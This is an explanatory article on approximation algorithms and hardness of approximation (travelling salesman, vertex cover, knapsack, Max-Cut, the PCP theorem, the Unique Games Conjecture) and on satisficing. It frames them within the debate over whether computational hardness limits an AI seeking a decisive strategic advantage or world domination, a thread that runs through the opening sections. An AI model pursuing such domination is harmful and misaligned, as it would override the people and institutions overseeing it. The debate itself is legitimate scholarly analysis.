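# Near-optimal strategy under computational limits: approximation, inapproximability and good-enough plans

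## What do optimal, near-optimal and good enough mean, and why is the best solution often out of reach?

Computational limits on planning are the bounds that mathematics and finite computing power place on how good a plan anyone can find. Many problems of routing, scheduling, design and competition have a best solution, but no known method finds it in reasonable time once the problem grows large. People disagree about whether this limits what a very capable AI could achieve against humanity. The engineer Keith Adams (2026) argued in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that hard problems limit any AI, however clever, just as they limit people. The writer Gwern Branwen counters in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* that theorems about hard problems prove at most that neither people nor machines are omnipotent.

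### A delivery route

A van leaves its depot, calls at 25 addresses and comes back, and the dispatcher wants the shortest round trip. This is the travelling salesman problem, the textbook example of an optimization problem. An optimization problem has a set of allowed solutions (here, every order of visiting the addresses), each with a value (the length of the trip), and the task is to find the solution with the best value. The travelling salesman problem covers any list of addresses, and one specific case, such as these 25 addresses and the distances between them, is called an instance.

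Suppose the optimal tour of this instance is 100 km long and the dispatcher has found one of 105 km. The dispatcher's tour has an optimality gap of 5%. "Near-optimal" means that this gap is small, but the term has no fixed threshold, so anyone who uses it ought to state the gap. In practice the dispatcher does not know the optimal length, but software can often prove a lower bound, for example that no tour is shorter than 98 km. The dispatcher's tour is 7 km longer than that bound, so its true gap is at most 7/98, or about 7.1%.

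If 105 km is also the best that any human planner has managed, the headroom is 5 km, or 4.8% of what the van now drives. No planner, however intelligent, can save more than that on this instance, but it might change the instance by adding a second van or moving the depot. *Complexity no Bar to AI* counts such changes among the ways around a hard problem, and gives the example of warehouses that put barcodes on the floor so that robots need not navigate as well as people do. A headroom figure therefore applies only to the problem as posed.

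### Why checking every tour fails

The obvious way to find the 100 km tour is to measure every tour. With $n$ addresses there are $n! = n \times (n-1) \times \cdots \times 1$ orders, but only half that many tours to measure, because a tour driven backwards has the same length. The table gives the time needed at a billion tours a second and at a quintillion ($10^{18}$), the speed one of the largest supercomputers would reach if each tour took a single operation.

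| Addresses | Different tours | At a billion a second | At a quintillion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 million | 0.002 seconds | instant |
| 15 | 650 billion | 11 minutes | instant |
| 20 | $1.2 \times 10^{18}$ | 39 years | 1.2 seconds |
| 25 | $7.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 250 million years | 90 days |
| 30 | $1.3 \times 10^{32}$ | $4 \times 10^{15}$ years | 4 million years |

Extra speed buys very little here. A machine a billion times faster, running for the same 39 years, gets from 20 addresses to 26.

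A huge number of candidates does not by itself make a problem hard. Twenty-five parcels can be arranged in $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ different orders, yet a clerk can sort them by weight with about a hundred comparisons. Routing has shortcuts too, but no known one is as good as the shortcut for sorting. A method published in 1962 by Richard Bellman and, independently, by Michael Held and Richard Karp stores the best way to cover each subset of addresses and builds longer routes from shorter ones. It takes roughly $n^2 2^n$ steps for $n$ addresses. At a billion steps a second, that is 21 seconds for 25 addresses and about 130,000 years for 60.

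### P, NP and NP-hard

Computer scientists call a method "fast" if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is bounded by a fixed power of the input size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, and "slow" otherwise. Doubling the number of addresses multiplies the work by eight for a method that takes $n^3$ steps, while adding just one address doubles the work for a method that takes $2^n$ steps.

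P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" comes with evidence that anyone can check in polynomial time. "Is there a tour of at most 102 km?" belongs to NP because the tour itself is the evidence, and anyone can check its length by adding up the legs. For "Is 100 km the shortest?", nobody knows of comparably short evidence that works for every instance.

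A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, theorists translate a known NP-hard problem into it. For example, it is NP-hard to decide whether a road map contains a loop that passes through each town exactly once. Suppose the map has 25 towns, and set the distance between two towns at 1 if a road joins them directly and at 2 if none does. The shortest tour then has length 25 if the loop exists and at least 26 if it does not. Anyone who could always find shortest tours quickly could therefore also decide quickly whether such loops exist, so finding shortest tours is NP-hard too.

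Adams gives two more standard examples: deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula, and packing the most valuable set of items into a bag with a weight limit. *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* adds exam timetables and wedding seating plans. No polynomial-time method solves every instance of any of these problems unless P = NP. Whether P = NP is still an open question, though nearly everyone who works on it expects the answer to be no.

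*Many Common Problems are NP-Hard* also makes the common mistake of taking "NP-hard" to mean "needs exponential time", which nobody ever proved. Many researchers did assume it for satisfiability, under the name of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, states as the claim that the worst case takes exponential time. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis with an algorithm that one of the company's Claude models had discovered. The algorithm handles formulas whose clauses contain three terms each, and the exponent in its running time grows more slowly than the number of variables $n$. That falls well short of polynomial time. A hypothetical running time of $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ would fit the same description, and for 10,000 variables it comes to about $10^{30}$ steps. P versus NP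 therefore remains open, but NP-hard problems can be easier than most people had supposed.

### Four things "hard" can mean

A proof that finding the shortest tour is NP-hard concerns exact solutions, in the worst case, as instances grow without limit. It does not show that the problem is also hard to approximate, hard on typical instances, or hard at the sizes that occur in practice, although people often assume it does.

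The approximation ratio of an algorithm is the worst-case factor, over all instances, between the value of its solution and the best possible value. If the shortest tour is 100 km, an algorithm with a ratio of 1.5 never returns one longer than 150 km, and it may well return one of 105 km. NP-hard problems differ enormously in how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the optimum. For packing the bag, efficient algorithms can get within any percentage of the optimum that the user chooses, while for some other problems even a rough guarantee is NP-hard to achieve. Many methods used in practice are heuristics with no useful guarantee. For example, driving to the nearest address not yet visited usually gives a tolerable tour, but on some maps it gives a poor one.

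A problem that is hard in the worst case may still be easy on the instances that usually come up. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that NP-hardness rules out a fast method for arbitrary instances, but any particular instance may have some regularity that a solver can exploit. *Complexity no Bar to AI* illustrates the gap between worst and usual cases with Quicksort, a popular sorting method. Sorting a million items with it takes on the order of a trillion steps in the worst case but usually only a few tens of millions, and programmers are happy to use it. For other problems, typical instances are hard too. Cryptographers need problems that are hard for nearly every randomly chosen key, so worst-case hardness alone is not enough for them.

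The size of the instance also matters. At a billion steps a second, a method that takes $2^n$ steps finishes an instance of size 30 in about a second, whereas a polynomial method that takes $n^{10}$ steps needs nearly a week. The exponential method is slower on large enough instances, but a user may never meet one that large. Solvers have found provably shortest tours through as many as 85,900 cities, according to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, although the problem is NP-hard and the number of possible tours has hundreds of thousands of digits.

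Adams's argument therefore needs more than NP-hardness. To constrain a capable AI, the problems it faces would have to be hard to approximate as well as to solve exactly, and hard on the instances and at the sizes relevant to its goals.

### Satisficing

Long before most of this theory existed, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon asked what a sensible agent does when it cannot compute the best choice. His paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) describes a person selling a house who regards 15,000 dollars as acceptable and takes the first offer above that. Simon pointed out that offers arrive one at a time, and the seller often has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, so the seller may take 16,000 dollars even though 25,000 would be better.

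The cut-off is the seller's aspiration level. It rises when satisfactory options prove easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so a search rarely goes on for ever. Simon tried the idea on two chess positions. Eight moves by each side allow about $10^{24}$ continuations, but Simon looked for a good move, one that led to a clearly won position, instead of the best move. He therefore had to examine fewer than 100 continuations in each position.

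Simon introduced the word "satisfice" in a 1956 paper. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he defined it as searching until an option meets the aspiration level and then stopping. An agent that does this doesn't have to weigh the benefit of further searching against the effort, a calculation that may be as intractable as the original choice. Simon also noted that one can satisfice either by finding the optimum of a simplified model or by finding a satisfactory solution to a more realistic one. He had taken the first approach to a factory's production schedule, assuming that all costs followed quadratic curves. This made the model's optimum easy to compute, but the resulting schedule was at best satisfactory for the real factory.

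Satisficing can be as hard as optimizing, depending on the aspiration level. A dispatcher who will accept anything under 110 km may finish quickly, but one who insists on the optimum of 100 km faces the full NP-hard problem. How well satisficing performs also depends on the setting. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, surveyed more than 60 years of research and concluded that it typically does worse than optimizing under risk, where the probabilities are known, but can be highly effective under uncertainty, where they are not.

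### Fifty-nine random draws

Even a crude search, such as random sampling, can find a high-ranking solution. Suppose a planner draws solutions at random, each as likely as any other, and keeps the best. The chance that one draw misses the top 5% is 0.95, so the chance that 59 independent draws all miss is $0.95^{59}$, or about 0.048. The planner therefore has a 95% chance of finding a solution in the top 5%, whether there are a thousand solutions or $10^{24}$. The same confidence takes 299 draws for the top 1% and about 3 million for the top millionth. In general, the number of draws needed is roughly 3 divided by the fraction wanted.

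A high-ranking plan can be easy to find and still be far from optimal, because rank measures how many solutions are worse and gives little indication of how much better the best one is. Take 1,000 addresses scattered at random over a square town 10 km across. A random tour is about 5,200 km long, because each leg crosses a good part of the town. Random tours also differ little in length, since the long and short legs average out, so a tour just inside the top 5% is still about 5,100 km long. The shortest tour is around 230 km. The best of 59 random tours will very probably be shorter than 95% of all tours, but it will still be about 22 times as long as the shortest.

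If nearly all solutions had values close to the optimum, a few random draws would be enough to find a good one. In problems like routing, where good solutions are rare and much better than the rest, a searcher has to use the structure of the problem. Even the simple rule of driving to the nearest unvisited address does far better than random sampling. The calculation also assumes that the planner can evaluate 59 plans before committing to one, which is easy with a map but harder when a plan can only be tried once.

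### Decisive advantage

Whether a plan is "good enough" depends on its purpose. In the dispute over AI, that purpose is usually what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination. Such a lead, also called a "decisive advantage", lets its holder prevail over all opposition. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) proposes a more specific definition, in which the holder has effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents.

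That reading comes close to what Simon meant by a won position in chess, one from which White has a strategy that wins whatever Black does. Both are thresholds, so a player in a won position does not need the quickest mate. Any move that keeps the position won is good enough, though the player can still make a mistake and lose the win. The 2023 version is also stricter than Bostrom's, because an agent might dominate the opponents it actually has while lacking an answer to some move that none of them would ever find.

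## How close to the best can an efficient algorithm guarantee to get?

An approximation ratio guarantees how close a solution is to the optimum, even when nobody knows the optimum. The guarantee comes from comparing the solution with a bound that is easy to compute. Suppose an algorithm computes a length that no tour can be shorter than, say 98 km, and always returns a tour at most 1.5 times that length. The optimum is at least 98 km, so the tour is also at most 1.5 times the optimum. Many such bounds come from a relaxation, which is a version of the problem with some of the rules dropped. Every solution to the original problem is also allowed in the relaxed one, so the relaxed optimum is at least as good as the true one.

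### Vertex cover

A museum wants to watch all its corridors, and a camera at a junction covers every corridor that meets there. Finding the smallest number of cameras is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. A very simple algorithm comes within a factor of 2:

1. Pick any corridor that has no camera at either end.
2. Put cameras at both ends.
3. Repeat until every corridor has a camera.

Suppose the algorithm picks 40 corridors and installs 80 cameras. No two of those corridors share a junction, because the second would already have had a camera when the algorithm reached it. (Mathematicians call such a set of links a matching.) Any arrangement therefore needs a separate camera for each of the 40, so the optimum is at least 40 and the algorithm has used at most twice as many as necessary. It uses exactly twice as many if the museum consists of 40 unconnected corridors, where 40 cameras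 are enough.

Decades of work produced no efficient algorithm with a fixed ratio below 2, even though installing both cameras looks wasteful. An AI-produced paper in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a list on the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's website, proves that achieving any such ratio is NP-hard.

### Knapsack

The goal in the knapsack problem is to find the most valuable load that fits in a bag with a weight limit. An exact method considers the items one at a time, updating a table of the lightest load for each possible total value. With $n$ items worth up to $V$ each, this takes about $n^2 V$ steps. That is not polynomial time, because a value of a billion takes only ten digits to write down, but the table then needs billions of entries.

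Rounding the values shrinks the table. Take a bag that holds 10 kg and four items:

| Item | Weight | Value | Value in hundreds, rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 kg | 8,000 | 80 |
| B | 3 kg | 3,110 | 31 |
| C | 5 kg | 5,590 | 55 |
| D | 5 kg | 5,580 | 55 |

The best load is C and D, worth 11,170. But the rounded values of A and B add up to 111, and those of C and D to only 110, so the algorithm packs A and B, worth 11,110. That is about 0.5% less than the best, and the algorithm's table covers totals up to 221 instead of 22,280.

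Rounding lowers each item's value by less than 100, so it lowers the value of any load of up to four items by less than 400. The algorithm finds the load with the highest rounded value, so the true value of that load is less than 400 below the optimum. Item A fits in the bag by itself, so the optimum is at least 8,000 and the loss is always under 5%.

To guarantee a loss of at most a fraction $\varepsilon$, the algorithm rounds values down to multiples of $\varepsilon V/n$. The total loss is then less than $\varepsilon V$, which is at most $\varepsilon$ times the optimum, and the table takes about $n^3/\varepsilon$ steps. For 100 items worth up to a billion each, the exact method takes $10^{13}$ steps, or nearly three hours at a billion steps a second. Limiting the loss to 1% takes $10^8$ steps, or a tenth of a second.

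A family of algorithms like this one, which can get within any chosen percentage of the best but takes longer as that percentage shrinks, is called an approximation scheme. For knapsack, halving the error only doubles the running time, but in other schemes the time grows much faster. Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell independently found schemes for tours in the plane, where distances are straight lines. Arora's scheme divides the map into smaller and smaller squares, lets the tour cross each side of a square only at a few fixed points, and assembles the best such tour from the best routes within the squares. More crossing points mean shorter detours, but the running time includes a factor of $\log n$ raised to a power proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. With 1,000 addresses, $\log n$ is about 10, so a power of 100 would make this factor $10^{100}$. Later schemes are faster, but their running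 time is still exponential in $1/\varepsilon$.

### Tours

Road distances are less regular than straight lines, but they usually obey the triangle inequality: going directly from one address to another is never longer than going through a third. Tours under this condition are called metric. In the 1970s Nicos Christofides and Anatoliy Serdyukov independently found an algorithm that always gets within a factor of 3/2:

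1. Build the shortest network of links that connects all the addresses. Adding the shortest links first, and skipping any that would close a loop, does this quickly. The network is shorter than the best tour, because removing one leg from that tour leaves a network that still connects everything.
2. Find the addresses where an odd number of links meet. There is always an even number of them, since every link has two ends. Join them in pairs, using new links of the smallest possible total length, which a polynomial-time algorithm can find.
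3. An even number of links now meets at every address, so a closed walk exists that uses each link exactly once. Follow it, but skip addresses already visited. By the triangle inequality, skipping never makes the trip longer.

The links added in the second step total at most half the length of the best tour. If the best tour skips every address that the second step does not pair, it becomes a loop through the remaining addresses that is no longer than the original tour. Every other leg of this loop gives one way of pairing the addresses, and the remaining legs give another. The two pairings together are as long as the loop, so the shorter one is at most half its length. If the best tour is 100 km, the network is under 100 km and the pairing is at most 50 km, so the algorithm's tour is under 150 km.

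Nobody improved on 3/2 for general metric tours until 2021, when Anna Karlin, Nathan Klein and Shayan Oveis Gharan reached 3/2 minus about $10^{-36}$. Their algorithm first solves a relaxation called the subtour linear program, in which a tour can include any fraction of the leg between two addresses. The fractions at each address must add up to 2, and the fractions on the legs connecting any group of addresses to the rest must add up to at least 2. The algorithm then draws a random connecting network in which each leg appears with a probability equal to its fraction, and pairs up the odd addresses as Christofides and Serdyukov did. On average the network is exactly as long as the relaxed optimum, so the whole improvement comes from proving that the pairing adds slightly less than half that length.

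Leonid Gurvits, Klein and Jonathan Leake increased the saving to $2.18 \times 10^{-34}$ in 2024, and *A Sharper Explicit Bound on the Subtour-LP Integrality Gap for Metric TSP* (2026) increased it to $2.06 \times 10^{-30}$, the current record. On a 100 km route, that saving is about a ten-billionth of the width of a proton. Both results improved only the analysis of the 2021 algorithm, which still produces the same tours.

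The true ratio of this algorithm may be much lower, but a proof that relies on the subtour bound alone cannot establish a ratio below 4/3. According to *Metric TSP subtour-LP integrality-gap constant*, a reference page on the problem, there are instances whose best tour comes arbitrarily close to 4/3 times the bound. Many researchers conjecture that the best tour is never more than 4/3 times the bound. Proving this would give a fast way to estimate the length of the best tour to within that factor, though not necessarily a fast way to find a tour within that factor.

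More structure in the distances allows better guarantees. In graphic tours, the distance between two points is the number of links on the shortest path between them in a network. *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* (Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel, 2026) lowered the ratio for graphic tours from 7/5 to 89/64, or about 1.391, the first improvement in 14 years. Its method, like some earlier ones, repairs odd points by deleting links as well as adding them.

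Liu, Spalding-Jamieson and Zheng (2026), in *Improved Approximation and Hardness Bounds for β-TSP*, studied routes on which a detour always takes noticeably longer than the direct leg, for example because every stop takes time. Suppose each leg takes between 10 and 12 minutes, including time at the stops. Any tour is then within 20% of the best, and their algorithm guarantees one within 10%, improving on the previous guarantee of about 17%. They devised the result with help from OpenAI's GPT 5.6.

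### Max-Cut

A school wants to divide its pupils between two classes so as to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. This is Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a network in two so that the largest number of links runs between the parts. Tossing a coin for each pupil separates half of the pairs on average, and so at least half of the optimum. Goemans and Williamson, in *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming*, published in 1995, raised this to 0.878 with the following algorithm:

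1. Give each pupil an arrow of length 1 from a common centre. In a real division all the arrows would lie along one line, with one class pointing left and the other right. The relaxation lets them point anywhere, in a space with as many dimensions as there are pupils. A quarrelling pair whose arrows form an angle $\theta$ scores $(1-\cos\theta)/2$, which is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they point in opposite directions.
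2. Find the arrows with the highest total score. Semidefinite programming, a standard optimization technique, does this in polynomial time to any precision required. Real divisions are still allowed and score one point for each separated pair, so the highest total is at least the optimum.
3. Cut the space with a random hyperplane through the centre (in three dimensions, an ordinary plane). The pupils on one side form one class and those on the other side form the second.

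The constant comes from the third step. A random hyperplane separates two arrows with probability $\theta/\pi$, with the angle in radians. For arrows at right angles the probability is 0.5 and so is the score. For opposite arrows both are 1. In between, the probability can fall below the score, and the smallest ratio of the two is

$$\min_{0<\theta\le\pi}\ \frac{\theta/\pi}{(1-\cos\theta)/2}\approx 0.87856.$$

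The ratio of probability to score is lowest at about 134 degrees, where the probability is 0.742 and the score is 0.845. Every pair's chance of separation is therefore at least 0.878 times its score. Summed over all pairs, this means the expected number separated is at least 0.878 times the relaxed total, and so at least 0.878 times the optimum, which the relaxed total always equals or exceeds.

If five pupils sit in a ring and each quarrels with both neighbours, no division into two classes separates more than four of the five quarrelling pairs, because the classes cannot alternate around an odd ring. The best relaxed solution places neighbouring arrows 144 degrees apart and scores 4.52, so the algorithm is guaranteed to separate at least 0.878 times that, or 3.97 pairs, on average. A random cut separates each pair with probability 144/180, or 0.8, which gives an average of exactly four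 pairs. Since four is also the maximum, the algorithm finds the optimum every time in this example.

A paper in the *OpenAI Math Collection* proves that guaranteeing any fixed fraction larger than this constant is NP-hard.

### From any percentage to almost nothing

The table orders these problems and several others by the best guarantee for an efficient algorithm. All of them are NP-hard.

| How close | Problem | Best guarantee |
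|---|---|---|
| Any percentage | Knapsack | Any chosen percentage, at modest cost |
| Any percentage | Tours in the plane | Any chosen percentage, at steep cost |
| Almost exact on large instances | Bin packing | Optimum plus a number of bins that grows like its logarithm |
| Constant factor | Max-Cut | 0.878 of the optimum |
| Constant factor | Graphic tours | 1.391 |
| Constant factor | Metric tours | 1.5 minus $2.06 \times 10^{-30}$ |
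| Constant factor | k-median | Below 2 |
| Constant factor | Vertex cover | 2 |
| Constant factor | Shortest superstring | 2 |
| Logarithmic factor | Set cover | About $\ln n$ |
| Almost nothing | Largest clique | Slightly better than $n$ |
| Almost nothing | Tours with arbitrary distances | No constant factor |

Tours appear in four rows. Liu and colleagues point out that what an efficient algorithm can guarantee for them depends on the distances, and that without the triangle inequality it cannot guarantee any constant factor unless P = NP.

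Several rows changed recently. The shortest superstring problem, which arises in genome assembly, is to find the shortest text that contains every fragment in a given set. *A Tight Cycle-Cover Inequality for Shortest Common Superstring* (Chukhin, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best ratio was 2.466 in August 2026. A result in OpenAI's collection then lowered it to 2.

The k-median problem is to place $k$ depots so that the total distance from customers to their nearest depot is as small as possible. For metric distances, the best guaranteed ratio to that minimum total fell from 2.613 to just above 2 in 2025, and *A Better-than-2 Approximation for k-Median Part I* (2026) gives a ratio below 2. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a ratio below $1+2/e$, about 1.736, unless P = NP. OpenAI's collection includes work on the exact threshold.

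Bin packing asks for the smallest number of equal bins that will hold a set of items. It is NP-hard to tell whether two bins are enough or three are necessary, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee a ratio below 3/2 on every instance unless P = NP. Much better guarantees are possible on large instances. An algorithm from 1982 uses more bins than the optimum, but the excess grows at most like the square of the optimum's logarithm. Rothvoss (2013), in *Approximating Bin Packing within O(log OPT *, log log OPT) bins*, made the first improvement in three decades, and Hoberg and Rothvoss (2015), in *A Logarithmic Additive Integrality Gap for Bin Packing*, reduced the excess to the order of the logarithm. Both proofs compare the packing with a relaxation that may use fractions of a filled bin. According to a result in OpenAI's collection, the true optimum can exceed this relaxed bound by any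 number of bins, so this comparison cannot prove that an algorithm always stays within a fixed number of bins of the optimum.

The set cover problem is to find the fewest sets that together contain all $n$ elements, for example the fewest ambulance stations that put 1,000 villages within reach. The greedy algorithm repeatedly chooses the station that reaches the most uncovered villages. If 10 stations are enough, one of them always reaches at least a tenth of the remaining villages, so each choice leaves at most nine tenths of them uncovered. After 70 choices, fewer than one village can remain, so all are covered. If $k$ sets are enough, the algorithm needs at most about $k \ln n$. *Greedy bi-criteria approximations for k-medians and k-means* (2016) traces this result to a 1974 paper by David Johnson. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee at most $c k \ln n$ sets for any constant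 $c < 1$, as *An improved approximation algorithm for k-Median* (2025) notes.

In a network of $n$ people, the largest clique is the largest group who all know each other. A group of one person is within a factor of $n$ of that size, and the best known guarantees for efficient algorithms improve on this factor by only a small power of $\log n$.

Clique and vertex cover are closely related, although efficient algorithms can approximate vertex cover far better. In the museum, no corridor joins any two junctions without cameras. Finding the largest such set of junctions is the clique problem with linked and unlinked pairs swapped. Suppose the museum has 1,000 junctions and needs 490 cameras. An algorithm that installs 980 cameras is within a factor of 2 of the minimum. But it leaves only 20 junctions without cameras when 510 were possible, so by that measure it is worse than the best by a factor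 of more than 25. The best arrangement is the same under both measures, but how close a plan comes to it can depend heavily on which measure is used.

### Guarantees and usual results

A guarantee covers the worst instance, and algorithms do better on most others. It is also a poor guide to which algorithm to use. Many people would place museum cameras by repeatedly choosing the junction with the most unwatched corridors. This usually takes fewer cameras than repeatedly picking an unwatched corridor and putting a camera at each end. The corridor method still has the better guarantee, because on specially built networks the junction method's ratio of cameras used to cameras needed grows with the logarithm of the network's size.

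The computed bound is often more informative than the ratio because it applies to the instance at hand. The dispatcher's bound of 98 km proved that the 105 km tour was at most 7.1% longer than optimal. A guarantee of 3/2 relative to the same bound would have allowed a tour of 147 km.

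## What do inapproximability theorems rule out?

Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better factor than 2 for museum cameras, or a better fraction than about 0.878 for Max-Cut. Theorists prove claims like this by showing that any algorithm with a better guarantee could be used to answer an NP-hard yes-or-no question. They cannot examine algorithms one at a time, because the claims also cover algorithms nobody has invented yet.

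### Gap reductions

The earlier road map has 25 towns, with a distance of 1 between towns joined by a road and 2 between all other pairs. The shortest tour has length 25 if a loop of roads visits every town once, and at least 26 if no such loop exists. An algorithm that always came within 3% of the shortest length would settle whether the loop exists, because 3% above 25 is only 25.75. With 1,000 towns, the two lengths are 1,000 and at least 1,001, so the guarantee would have to be better than 0.1%.

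If the distances need not obey the triangle inequality, the distance between unconnected towns can be a million instead of 2. The shortest tour of 25 towns is still 25 long if the loop exists, but otherwise it is at least 1,000,024. Even an algorithm with a ratio of 1,000 is then enough to determine whether the loop exists, because it returns a tour at most 25,000 long if the loop exists, and every tour is longer than a million if it doesn't.

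This is a gap reduction, and it always has the same steps:

1. Start from a yes-or-no question that is NP-hard.
2. Translate it, in polynomial time, into an optimization problem whose best value is at most $a$ if the answer is yes and more than $ra$ if the answer is no.
3. Run an approximation algorithm with ratio $r$. Its solution costs at most $ra$ if the answer is yes and more than $ra$ if it is no, so the cost reveals the answer.

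Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tour within a finite ratio of the shortest one when distances are arbitrary, because the penalty for a missing road can be made as large as needed. *TSP with Predictions* (2026) credits this result to Sahni and Gonzalez (1976) and proves that it still holds when the algorithm receives predictions with an arbitrarily small error.

The triangle inequality rules out such penalties. If two unconnected towns both have roads of length 1 to a third town, the distance between the two cannot exceed 2. For metric tours, and for most other problems, a proof has to create the gap another way.

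### The PCP theorem

Logical formulas have the same difficulty. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$x$ or not $y$ or $z$", each of which holds if at least one of its three parts is true. The goal in Max-3SAT is to set each variable to true or false so that as many clauses as possible hold. Telling whether some assignment satisfies every clause is NP-hard. But an unsatisfiable formula with a million clauses may have an assignment that satisfies 999,999 of them, and accuracy to within 1% is not enough to distinguish it from a satisfiable formula.

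The PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, which Sanjeev Arora and several colleagues proved in the early 1990s, closes this loophole. Anyone who has evidence for a "yes" to an NP question can rewrite it as a longer proof that a checker can test by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. A correctly written proof always passes if the answer is yes, while every attempted proof fails at least half of the time if the answer is no. In an ordinary proof, the only mistake may be on one line out of a million, but the new format spreads the effects of any mistake across the whole proof.

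The theorem also limits the checker to a number of coin tosses that grows logarithmically with the input size, and this limit lets us turn the theorem into a gap. Thirty tosses allow about a billion spot checks, and in general the number of checks is polynomial in the input size, so a computer can list them all. Each check depends on a few bits of the proof, so it can be written as a short list of three-part clauses, say 50. Together these lists form one large formula, whose variables are the bits of the proof and some auxiliary ones.

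If the answer to the original question is yes, some assignment satisfies every clause. If the answer is no, at least half of the checks fail whatever the bits are, and each failed check leaves at least one of its 50 clauses unsatisfied. Every assignment therefore leaves at least 1% of all clauses unsatisfied. An algorithm that always satisfied more than 99% of the maximum number of clauses that can be satisfied together would therefore answer the original question.

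The actual constants were at first about this small. *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* (Håstad, 2001) dates the first explicit bound to 1993. Under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, that bound implies that it is hard to guarantee more than 93/94 of the optimum, or 98.9%. By 1998 theorists had lowered the figure to 77/80, or 96.25%.

### Håstad's theorem

The simplest approach to Max-3SAT is to set each variable by a coin toss. A clause with three different variables fails for only one of their eight possible settings, so this satisfies 7/8 of the clauses on average. A deterministic algorithm can guarantee at least that fraction. It sets the variables one at a time, calculates how many clauses would be satisfied on average under each value if the remaining variables were set at random, and keeps the value with the higher average. The average never falls below 7/8 of the clauses,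 so the final assignment satisfies at least that many.

Håstad proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more, unless P = NP. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which no assignment satisfies more than a fraction $7/8+\varepsilon$ of the clauses. The result applies even to algorithms that only estimate how many clauses the best assignment satisfies.

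The proof first uses a game to widen the gap from the PCP theorem. Two witnesses agree on a strategy and then go into separate rooms. A checker picks a random clause, asks the first witness for the values of its three variables, and asks the second for the value of one of them. The witnesses pass if the first witness's values satisfy the clause and both give the same value for the shared variable. If some assignment satisfies the whole formula, they can both answer from it and always pass.

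Suppose instead that every assignment breaks at least 1% of the clauses. The second witness's answers form an assignment, so they break the chosen clause at least 1% of the time. When they do, the first witness must contradict the second on at least one of the clause's three variables, and the checker has at least a one-in-three chance of asking about a variable on which they disagree. The witnesses therefore fail at least one game in 300 on average. Ran Raz proved that asking enough such questions at once makes their chance of passing as small as desired, but this also enlarges the set of possible answers.

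Label cover is the problem of choosing answers that pass as many of these checks as possible. *Håstad's 3-bit PCP* (Harsha and Roy, 2010) starts from label cover to build Håstad's construction, which encodes the witnesses' long answers as tables of bits. The checker reads only three bits and accepts or rejects based on whether the number of ones among them is even or odd.

Each such check is an equation stating that $x+y+z$ is even or that it is odd. If some assignment satisfies all the equations, Gaussian elimination finds it quickly, but the method fails when a few equations are wrong. Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to tell systems in which some assignment satisfies nearly all the equations from systems in which no assignment satisfies much more than half, the fraction a random assignment satisfies on average.

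Small building blocks called gadgets carry this gap over to other problems. The gadget for turning equations into clauses replaces each equation with four clauses, each excluding one of the settings that violate it. An assignment that satisfies the equation satisfies all four clauses, and an assignment that violates it breaks exactly one. A thousand equations become 4,000 clauses. If some assignment satisfies nearly all the equations, it also satisfies nearly all the clauses. If every assignment violates about half of the equations, about 500 clauses always fail and at most about 3,500 hold, which is 7/8 of the total. Håstad needed a separate test to cover formulas that some assignment satisfies completely.

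A different gadget turns the same equations into a museum. Each equation becomes four junctions, one for each setting of its variables that satisfies it, and a corridor joins any two junctions whose settings contradict each other. Every corridor needs a camera at one end or both, so the settings at junctions without cameras all agree, and each equation has at most one such junction. The largest possible number of junctions without cameras therefore equals the largest number of equations that a single assignment can satisfy. For 1,000 equations and 4,000 junctions, the museum needs about 3,000 cameras in the first case and about 3,500 in the second. Guaranteeing a ratio below 7/6 for vertex cover is therefore NP-hard.

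### The Unique Games Conjecture

The hardness result for Max-3SAT matched the best algorithm exactly, but many other problems still had a gap between the two. For Max-Cut, Håstad's hardness bound was 16/17, or 0.941, using a gadget by Luca Trevisan and colleagues, while the Goemans–Williamson algorithm guarantees 0.878. For vertex cover, the hardness bound was 7/6 and the best algorithm guaranteed a factor of 2. In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed a conjecture that would close such gaps.

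In a unique game, each node of a network gets one of $k$ colours. Every link has a rule that pairs each colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other, and the aim is to satisfy as many rules as possible. Khot's survey *Hardness of Approximation* writes the rules as equations of the form $x_i - x_j = c$, so the value of one variable determines the other. Max-Cut is a unique game with two colours, where every rule requires the two ends to differ.

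If some colouring satisfies every rule, finding one is easy. Once one node has a colour, the rules determine its neighbours' colours, then their neighbours' colours, and so on. If this leads to a contradiction, the search starts again with another colour for the first node. When even 1% of the rules have to fail, these deductions are no longer reliable, because any rule they use may be one that fails.

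Khot conjectured that for any $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ above zero, there is a number of colours for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some colouring satisfies at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the rules from games in which none satisfies more than $\delta$. If the conjecture is true, then with enough colours it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which some colouring satisfies at least 99% of the rules from games in which none satisfies more than 1%.

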